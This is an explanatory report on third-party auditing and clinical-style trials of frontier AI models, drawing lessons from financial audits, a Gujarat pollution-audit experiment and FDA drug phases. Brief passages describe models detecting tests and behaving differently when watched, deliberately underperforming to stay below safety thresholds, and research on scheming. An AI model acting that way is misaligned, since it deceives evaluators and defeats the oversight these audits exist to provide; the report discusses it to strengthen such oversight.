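# Independent audits and clinical-style trials of AI models: what outside testing can and cannot establish

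## What it means to audit or trial an AI model

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that makes it, by people who neither built the model nor are buying it. The auditors check the company's claims or practices against set criteria and report a conclusion. A trial, a term AI researchers borrowed from medicine, is an experiment in which researchers let one group of people use the model but not another, then compare how the two groups fare. Both are kinds of third-party assessment, which includes any outside examination, however informal. These assessments aim to provide assurance, which is the degree of justified confidence that an assessment gives someone relying on it.

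By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). That same month, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model leaves the class as newer ones overtake it. Engineers write code that sets up a network and a training procedure, which then adjusts a vast quantity of numbers, the model's weights, until the network is good at continuing text. Further training gets it to follow instructions. The model's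 behaviour depends on those weights, so a reviewer cannot determine it by reading the code. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) notes that a language model's overall performance is predictable, but its performance on a specific task may not be. Assessors therefore have to experiment with the model, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

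### Who tests, and what the result amounts to

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency, sorts assessors by their interest in the product. The developer is the first party. It knows the model best and has the most to gain from a good result. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason to bring in outsiders. The customer is the second party. StandardsPortal's *Second-Party Conformity Assessment* describes a buyer or user who checks that a product meets the relevant requirements. For example, a bank might test a model on old loan files before signing a contract. The bank runs such a test for its own purposes and has little reason to publish the results. A third party has no interest in the sale. NIST puts government in a separate category because of its regulatory role, but this report treats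 government institutes that test AI models as third parties, even though other arms of the same governments buy AI.

Tests, audits and certifications also produce different kinds of result. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) sets out the international vocabulary. A test determines some characteristic of an object by a specified procedure and produces data without a verdict. In an audit, auditors systematically gather records and other information and judge how far the object meets specified requirements. In a certification, an independent body reviews the evidence and issues a statement that the product, system or person fulfils the requirements. Some certificates also require surveillance, in which the checks are repeated to see whether the statement still holds. Accreditation is a check on the certifier. When the manufacturer issues the statement itself, it is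 called a supplier's declaration of conformity, which Carnahan and Phelps consider suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it.

By these definitions, most outside work on frontier models has been testing rather than auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR, one of the best-known evaluation groups, "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and classes tests for dangerous capabilities as generating facts. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. They did count a METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a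 scale of how much confidence an audit supports. If an outside group tested a model before release, that does not mean the group found the model safe or was asked to judge whether it was.

### Model, product and company

An assessor can examine the model, the product a company builds on it, or the company's practices. Mökander and colleagues call these model audits, application audits and governance audits, and argue that the results of each should inform the others.

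A chat product wraps the model in standing instructions, filters on what goes in and out, links to search engines and other tools, and perhaps a memory of past conversations. Changing a filter changes how the product behaves, even though the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still enable harm once someone builds it into an agent that chains many actions together, while strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe needs a standard that covers the heating element as well as the cord.

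Company practices matter because some dangers arise outside the product. A developer may run a stronger model internally than any it sells. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. They call it an "abstraction error" to treat a sound finding about one component as a finding about the whole company. To avoid this, they propose making the company the main unit of analysis, including its computing hardware, because records of hardware use can reveal undisclosed training runs. They concede that this is hard to achieve in practice.

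### Kinds of access

What an assessor can find out depends heavily on what the company lets them see. The table follows the categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and adds a category for interviews, taken from Brundage and colleagues.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Test questions; attacks by trial and error |
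| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | The weights and the activations (the values inside the network as it runs), with permission to modify the model | Computed attacks; study of internal mechanisms; retraining to bring out hidden abilities |
| Non-public documents | Training details, internal test results, incident reports, records of decisions | Tracing a fault to its source; checking a claim against the files |
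| Interviews | Staff accounts of how work is done | Comparing written policy with practice |

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box testing alone, in which the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The assessor has to guess which inputs matter, can miss rare failures, and cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, the assessor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden output, instead of searching for them by trial and error. The assessor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back. Developers can allow this through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which assessors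 run whatever analysis they like on the company's system but cannot copy the model's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the simpler method, as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: it works on models of any design, it carries fewer risks than stronger access, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage holds only if the tested version is the one the public uses and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The second condition has become doubtful. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators trying to work out how a model that detects it is being watched would behave if it weren't.

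There are also limits to what auditors can learn from documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

In practice, outsiders have had little access, though they gained more during 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of pilots in which outsiders saw some internal documents, the model's written reasoning and versions with the safety training removed, but they knew of only one staff interview. By June, METR had worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". This is a form of embedded evaluator,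 an outsider who works inside the company with access close to that of its employees. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised.

### The main assessors

METR is a non-profit that tests how far AI agents can carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told TIME that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing such evaluations. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave and why. In August 2026 it reported that models answered the same task somewhat more cautiously when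 the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch.

Commercial certification of AI models is at an earlier stage. Underwriters Laboratories has long certified consumer products for manufacturers that choose to pay. For AI, the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

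All of this depends on companies choosing to cooperate, as Axios points out, and evaluators rely on those companies for access and sometimes for money. Assessors could also gain from more auditing, though that does not make the case for it wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes the fullest case, has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, all of which could expect more work if its recommendations were adopted.

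### Four questions

People bring very different questions to outside assessors under the single heading of safety, and evidence that settles one may be nearly useless for another. In rough order of difficulty they are:

1. Did the model do X under these conditions?
2. Is this stated claim supported?
3. Does this safeguard operate?
4. Is the overall risk acceptable?

If a model writes working attack code in response to a prompt, the transcript proves that it did. If testers find nothing, that is much weaker evidence, because they tried only the prompts they thought of and had limited time. Brundage and colleagues describe the worst behaviour that an evaluation finds as only a lower limit on the worst the system could do.

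Judging a claim also requires inference. Suppose a developer states that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and offers a low score on a set of biology questions as evidence. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says a reviewer should ask whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology, and whether the conclusion goes further than the data. To do this, the reviewer needs the test materials and a claim precise enough to be shown false. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies' claims about how well their protections work are often too vague to verify.

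To assess a safeguard, an auditor has to examine the live system and think like someone trying to get past it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what is running. An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, and a test on one account will not show whether the company would notice. Some safeguards are rules for staff, such as a requirement to complete certain tests before release. An auditor needs records and interviews to learn whether staff followed such a rule under a deadline. The order of difficulty is only approximate here, since confirming that a filter is switched on may take minutes, while checking a broad claim about what a model cannot do could take a team months.

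Overall risk includes everything above, plus who might cause harm, by what route, how likely it is and how bad it would be, across all the company's systems and not only the ones it chose to show. Measurement alone cannot settle how much risk is tolerable, because two assessors could agree on every fact and still disagree on the answer. Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer decides, taking into account where and how it will release the model. Brundage and colleagues observe that the threshold varies between organisations and is often unwritten. An outside assessor can show that the developer's reasoning is weak, but whether the assessor, the company or a government has the standing to accept a risk on the public's behalf is a political question.

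### Three borrowed models

A financial audit is one way to check claims. An outsider reads a company's confidential books and gives an opinion, at a stated level of confidence, on whether management's published accounts are fair. Readers can then rely on the accounts without seeing the books. The opinion doesn't cover whether the business is a good one.

A drug trial estimates the effect of a drug. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison group, so the groups are alike on average, and a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the drug. The equivalent for an AI model is a randomised controlled trial of uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. Such a trial measures what people using the model achieve under given conditions.

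A product label is meant to give buyers facts in a standard form, including known hazards, so they can compare products quickly. Its value depends on how well those facts have been checked. Carnahan and Phelps explain that the US government's Energy Star label relies on independent certification to keep consumers' trust. The closest equivalent for AI is the system card, a document the developer writes to describe a model's properties and risks. The format differs between companies, and Brundage and colleagues found that the cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them or explaining what they did.

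## What financial auditing shows about outside checks

Readers of a company's accounts have much the same problem as readers of a system card, because the company wrote the document and the records behind it are private. Financial auditors have worked on this problem since the 19th century, when, as Brundage and colleagues recount, money was crossing borders to build American railways. Auditors now have an established procedure for examining private records and publishing an opinion on the accounts, but it has a long history of failures.

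### How an auditor reaches an opinion

Management prepares the accounts, and each figure in them implies several claims, which auditors call assertions. If a manufacturer reports $40 million of inventory, its management is asserting that the inventory exists, that the company owns it, that none has been left out and that $40 million is a reasonable valuation. Any one of these could be false while the others are true, so the auditor needs evidence for each.

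The auditor first decides how large an error must be to matter. An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $1 million for a company earning $20 million before tax. Auditors adjust this threshold for context, since even a small error matters if it turns a loss into a profit.

Next the auditor examines the company's internal controls, the routines that should prevent or catch errors. One control might be a monthly stock count by someone who doesn't keep the stock records. The auditor asks whether the control would work if staff followed it, then checks a selection of months to see whether they did. If the controls pass both checks, the auditor can test the figures less.

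That direct testing relies on samples. To test whether the stock exists, the auditor picks items from the stock list and looks for them on the shelf. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor picks items from the shelf and looks for them on the list. Suppose the auditor checks $4 million of the stock and finds that the company has overstated it by $60,000, or 1.5%. At that rate, the error across the full $40 million would be $600,000. This is under the $1 million threshold, but the sample may understate the error by chance, so the auditor adds an allowance for that and may need to test more items before accepting the figure.

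Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which means high confidence that the accounts contain no material error. They cannot give absolute assurance because they see only samples, many figures are estimates about the future (such as how many borrowers will default), and people who forge documents together can fool a careful auditor. Accountants also offer a cheaper service called a review, which gives limited assurance. They mostly ask questions and compare figures, then report whether anything made them think the accounts were wrong.

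Most audits of listed companies end in an unqualified or "clean" opinion, which states that the accounts are fair in all material respects under the accounting rules. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a specific matter, and an adverse opinion rejects the accounts as a whole. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion, so a company gains little by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow this precedent by drawing adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

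Auditors who give a clean opinion are not claiming that every figure is right or that nobody in the company is committing fraud. They are also not promising that the company will survive, although US auditors must say so if they seriously doubt that it will last the next year. The public often expects more than this, and accountants call the difference the "expectations gap".

### Enron, Wirecard and the repairs

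Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that Enron was paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and that the consulting meant Andersen was auditing work it had helped design. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice over the shredding of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing.

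Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made chief executives personally certify the accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors, but companies continued to pay their own auditors.

Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020. EY had given it clean opinions for about a decade, then refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in cash. Wirecard soon conceded that the money probably did not exist. In earlier years EY had reportedly accepted a trustee's paperwork instead of confirming balances directly with the bank. Brundage and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of the pressure on auditors to keep large clients. It also shows that a bank's own confirmation is much stronger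 evidence than a document that reaches the auditor through the client.

### What inspectors find when they check the auditors

Each year the PCAOB reviews a selection of audits and reports how many had a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The latest results came out on 13 August 2026. The table gives rates for the six largest firms, taken from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (2026).

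| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

For the first four firms, known as the Big Four, the combined rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. It had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms do worse. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for all inspected firms in 2024, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives 66% for audits of brokerages in 2025.

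These rates don't measure how often company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public filings, but not the client's books or managers, so they often cannot tell whether a badly supported opinion was also incorrect. They identified no incorrect opinion among KPMG's eight deficient audits. Inspectors also focus on riskier audits. Of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed, they chose 48 because of risk and only 12 at random, and all eight deficient audits were among those 48. But they read only part of each audit and may miss problems elsewhere in it.

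The improvement is disputed. EY attributes it to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest fall at 1 in 14,000, but a more lenient inspector could produce the same fall as better auditing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but he admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps such challenges secret. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the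 largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be useful, but readers would then have to judge whether both the inspectors and the auditors were independent.

### The Gujarat experiment

Scandals cannot show how much harm comes from clients paying their auditors, because nobody sees how the same audits would have turned out under a different arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that made this comparison for pollution audits. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

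Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke. The rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their licence for false reports. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

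The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half came under new rules, which differed from the old ones in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
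4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges re-check some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The re-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of re-checked readings met the standard, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut these false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

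Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so better auditors don't explain the result. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones. Some false reporting continued. Even under the new rules, auditors put 39% of smoke readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the likelihood of a penalty. The regulator usually moved to close a plant or cut off its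 power when readings were over ten times the limit, but seldom when they were just above it.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show that central payment alone would have worked. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win more business whoever paid the fee, and without re-checks an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. However, that comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

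### Who should pay for an AI audit

Duflo and colleagues believe that every third-party audit market has this conflict of interest. In all the markets they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They also note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission unsuccessfully urged Congress to make companies rotate their auditors.

AI assessors are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues agree that fees should not depend on findings, but they think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of getting more work. They list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate answers because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage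 and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is so little evidence on them, but they call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Financial auditing has other safeguards that are harder to copy for AI. Some rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it pays 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below those limits. Many of the people with the right expertise also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

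The Gujarat result supports random assignment and re-checks for AI audits, but conditions there were unusually favourable. Pollution has a standard unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. A second AI assessor would need the same version of the model and the same access, and might still get a different result because they were better at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do the same work, whereas AI assessors are few and tend to specialise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as one surely would with a frontier AI developer.

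A regulator also backed the experiment. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the state pollution board approved the changes and had people on the study team. The board could also shut plants down. Most frontier AI assessors have no regulator with that power behind them, and they depend on developers for access to the next model, which is as valuable as the fee. A central fund would not remove that dependence, because someone other than the developer would have to decide which assessors get access.

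### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which extend accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance to frontier AI. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below, and the last column shows what a reader must still take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors do | What the reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
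| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities; try to break safeguards; interview key staff | The company's statements are true, it has no relevant undisclosed systems, and harder testing would not reveal more |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; safety documents, decision records and samples of training logs | Repeat some of the company's own tests; interview staff across departments; check that the tested model is the one in use | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
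| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Monitor models and computing use continuously; review major decisions as they happen | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access for several independent teams, including to hardware | Check tamper-evident logs; inspect sites at short notice; pay whistleblowers for reporting hidden computing | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

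An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion covers one system over a short period, and some professions would not call this work an audit. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company followed its own release procedure for that system. An auditor would need AAL-3 to state that there were no large undisclosed training runs.

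The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 would satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. AAL-4 is meant for such a skeptic, and it is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties because financial auditing has no equivalent.

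In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guessed that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year. They want auditors to be accredited from AAL-2 upwards, but someone would first have to set up an accreditation scheme.

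The scale makes it much harder to pass off a brief test as a full investigation. The levels rank audits by access and effort, so an AAL-2 audit is more thorough than an AAL-1 audit. But the proposal gives no estimate of how often audits at any level reach the wrong conclusion.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A financial auditor can call a figure wrong because accounting rules specify how to calculate it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough. Auditors can use laws, industry practice or the company's own policies in the meantime, but a company can easily comply with its own policies if they promise very little. Materiality is also unsettled, because AI has no counterpart to the threshold of 5% of profit often used in financial audits.

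Accounts also have a built-in cross-check. In double-entry bookkeeping, the company records each transaction in two places, so a fake sale also needs fake cash or a fake debt from a customer. Banks and customers keep their own records, and an auditor can check with them, which is how Wirecard's missing billions were eventually exposed. A model's abilities have no such second record. The closest equivalent is compute accounting, which compares hardware records with declared training runs. It might reveal a hidden run, but not what the model learned from it.

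Sampling also works less well for AI models than for financial accounts. A stock list is finite, and an error in one item usually has a limited effect on the total. The possible inputs to a model are practically endless, and some users deliberately search for the worst ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1.5% of test prompts, an auditor cannot dismiss that as immaterial, as they might a 1.5% error in the value of stock. Audit results also go out of date faster for models, because accounts describe a year that has ended, while a developer can change a model or its filters the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts they rest on change, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count.

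Finally, a model that detects a test could deliberately underperform to stay below a safety threshold, whereas stock does not change when someone counts it. Gujarat's plants could similarly run their pollution controls just for the audit because they knew the date in advance, which is one reason the unannounced re-checks were valuable. For a model, the equivalent of an unannounced check is a test it cannot tell apart from ordinary use.

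## How drug trials work and where the comparison with AI holds

Financial auditors check what a company has already claimed. Drug regulators make a company run experiments before it can sell a drug. People have proposed an "FDA for AI", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, since at least 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

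### The four phases

A company first tests a new drug on animals, then sends the FDA the results and its plans for human trials. The agency has 30 days to object. The trials usually run in three phases before approval, with a fourth afterwards. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
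| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | What does the drug do in the body, and how much can people tolerate? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and what are the common side effects? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | What harms did the earlier phases miss? | |

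At these rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Running the phases in this order keeps the number of people exposed small while researchers know least about the drug. Each phase also gives researchers information they need to design the next one. For example, they cannot plan a good phase 2 trial until phase 1 has shown which doses people can tolerate.

The FDA long expected two successful large trials before approval. In February 2026 two of its leaders announced that one would normally be enough if other evidence supported it, such as animal studies or results from similar drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former officials said they were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

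### Why the trials have this design

Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover after taking a new drug. We can't tell from this how much the drug helped, because 55 of them might have recovered anyway. Researchers therefore need a control group, which shows what would have happened without the treatment.

If doctors chose who got the drug, they might pick healthier patients without meaning to, and the comparison would be unfair. Random assignment guards against this, even for differences that nobody thought to measure. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) also recommends blinding, which means neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the drug. Patients who know they are taking it may report feeling better because they expect to. Blinding is rarely possible in a trial of a chatbot, since people can tell whether they are using one.

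Researchers also name the main outcome, or endpoint, in advance and register it publicly. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report whichever looked best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers check 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A trial that finds no difference needs careful interpretation. The FDA warns that showing a new drug to be no worse than an old one proves little unless the trial could have distinguished an effective drug from an ineffective one. Similarly, a finding that an AI model gave people no uplift on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the trial used realistic tasks and had enough participants who knew how to use the model well.

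Surveillance after approval is necessary because even a large trial misses rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000 and 1,500 people take the drug in a trial, there is only a 14% chance that any of them will have it.

### Approval regulation

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Other rules have only one of these parts. For instance, a government might require companies to report test results but have no power to stop a release.

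Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they need the results to get a licence. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because their newest drugs earn the most and they will soon need approval for the next one. Frontier AI companies also depend heavily on their newest products, so a veto would probably have a similar effect.

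The FDA gained its power to block new drugs in stages. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress required companies to show that the drug worked too.

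### Matching the phases to AI

AI developers often release models in stages that resemble the phases of a drug trial, although no regulator has to approve the move from one to the next.

| Drug stage | Closest AI equivalent | What corresponds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies and phase 1 | Internal testing | A small team looks for serious harm under controlled conditions | A defined dose |
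| Phase 2 | Limited release | A small group uses the product under close observation | A target condition |
| Phase 3 | Wider release | Many people use it, so less common problems appear | A known population at risk, and usually a control group |
| Phase 4 | Monitoring in use | Reports of harm can lead to warnings or withdrawal | A stable product |

A phase 1 researcher can report that patients tolerated 50 milligrams but not 200. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a dose is the computing time, number of attempts and tools that a tester gives it. Ten minutes with no internet access is a low dose. Some users will give the model far more, and there is no agreed maximum for testers to use.

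A drug is also tested for a particular condition, so researchers know what to measure and how much harm to accept. Regulators allow side effects in a cancer drug that they would not allow in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single use, so no one outcome can show whether it works or whether its benefits justify its risks. A company can still release a model to selected customers and learn what problems they run into, but those customers may be more careful than the general public.

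In a phase 3 trial, the people at risk are mostly the patients, who have agreed to take part. But someone can lose their savings to an AI-written scam without using the model, so a study that followed only its users would miss the victim. Phase 3 also comes before the decision to sell the drug, whereas a model usually goes on sale when it is widely released.

Monitoring is easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can log how people use a model that runs on its own servers, while drug regulators rely heavily on doctors to report problems. But a drug stays the same from year to year, whereas a developer may change a model several times before anyone has enough reports to see a pattern.

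### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Because of these gaps, Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simple approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly. Part of the problem is defining the product to be approved. After release, a customer can train a model further or build it into software that gives it new abilities, and either change can alter the risk. If every change needed approval, the regulator could never keep up, but if none did, people would soon be using something it had never reviewed. Evidence would also be harder to pool, because patients' results can be combined only if they all took the same drug, and users of a modified model may not be using the same product.

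This objection is weaker where the developer runs the model on its own servers and controls the changes, because a regulator could then specify which changes need a new review. The FDA does something similar for medical AI through predetermined change control plans, which set limits on updates in advance, as *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* explains. This approach seems much harder to apply to a model that anyone can download and modify.

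Carpenter and Ezell give more weight to uncertainty about the harms. Drug researchers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate how often it happens. With AI, experts may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that no one has thought of, so testers would not look for them. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

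An AI model may also cause harm before its release, and the harm may spread beyond the user. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves could steal a dangerous model, or another laboratory could build one like it. Approval at launch might therefore come too late. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres where they take place. Because the effects could cross borders, a strict regulator in one country would need other countries to adopt similar rules.

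Testing requirements are harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A company can hardly hide a drug trial, because it has to register the drug and work with hospitals, whereas an AI developer can run its tests privately. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to do tests once it can no longer withhold approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

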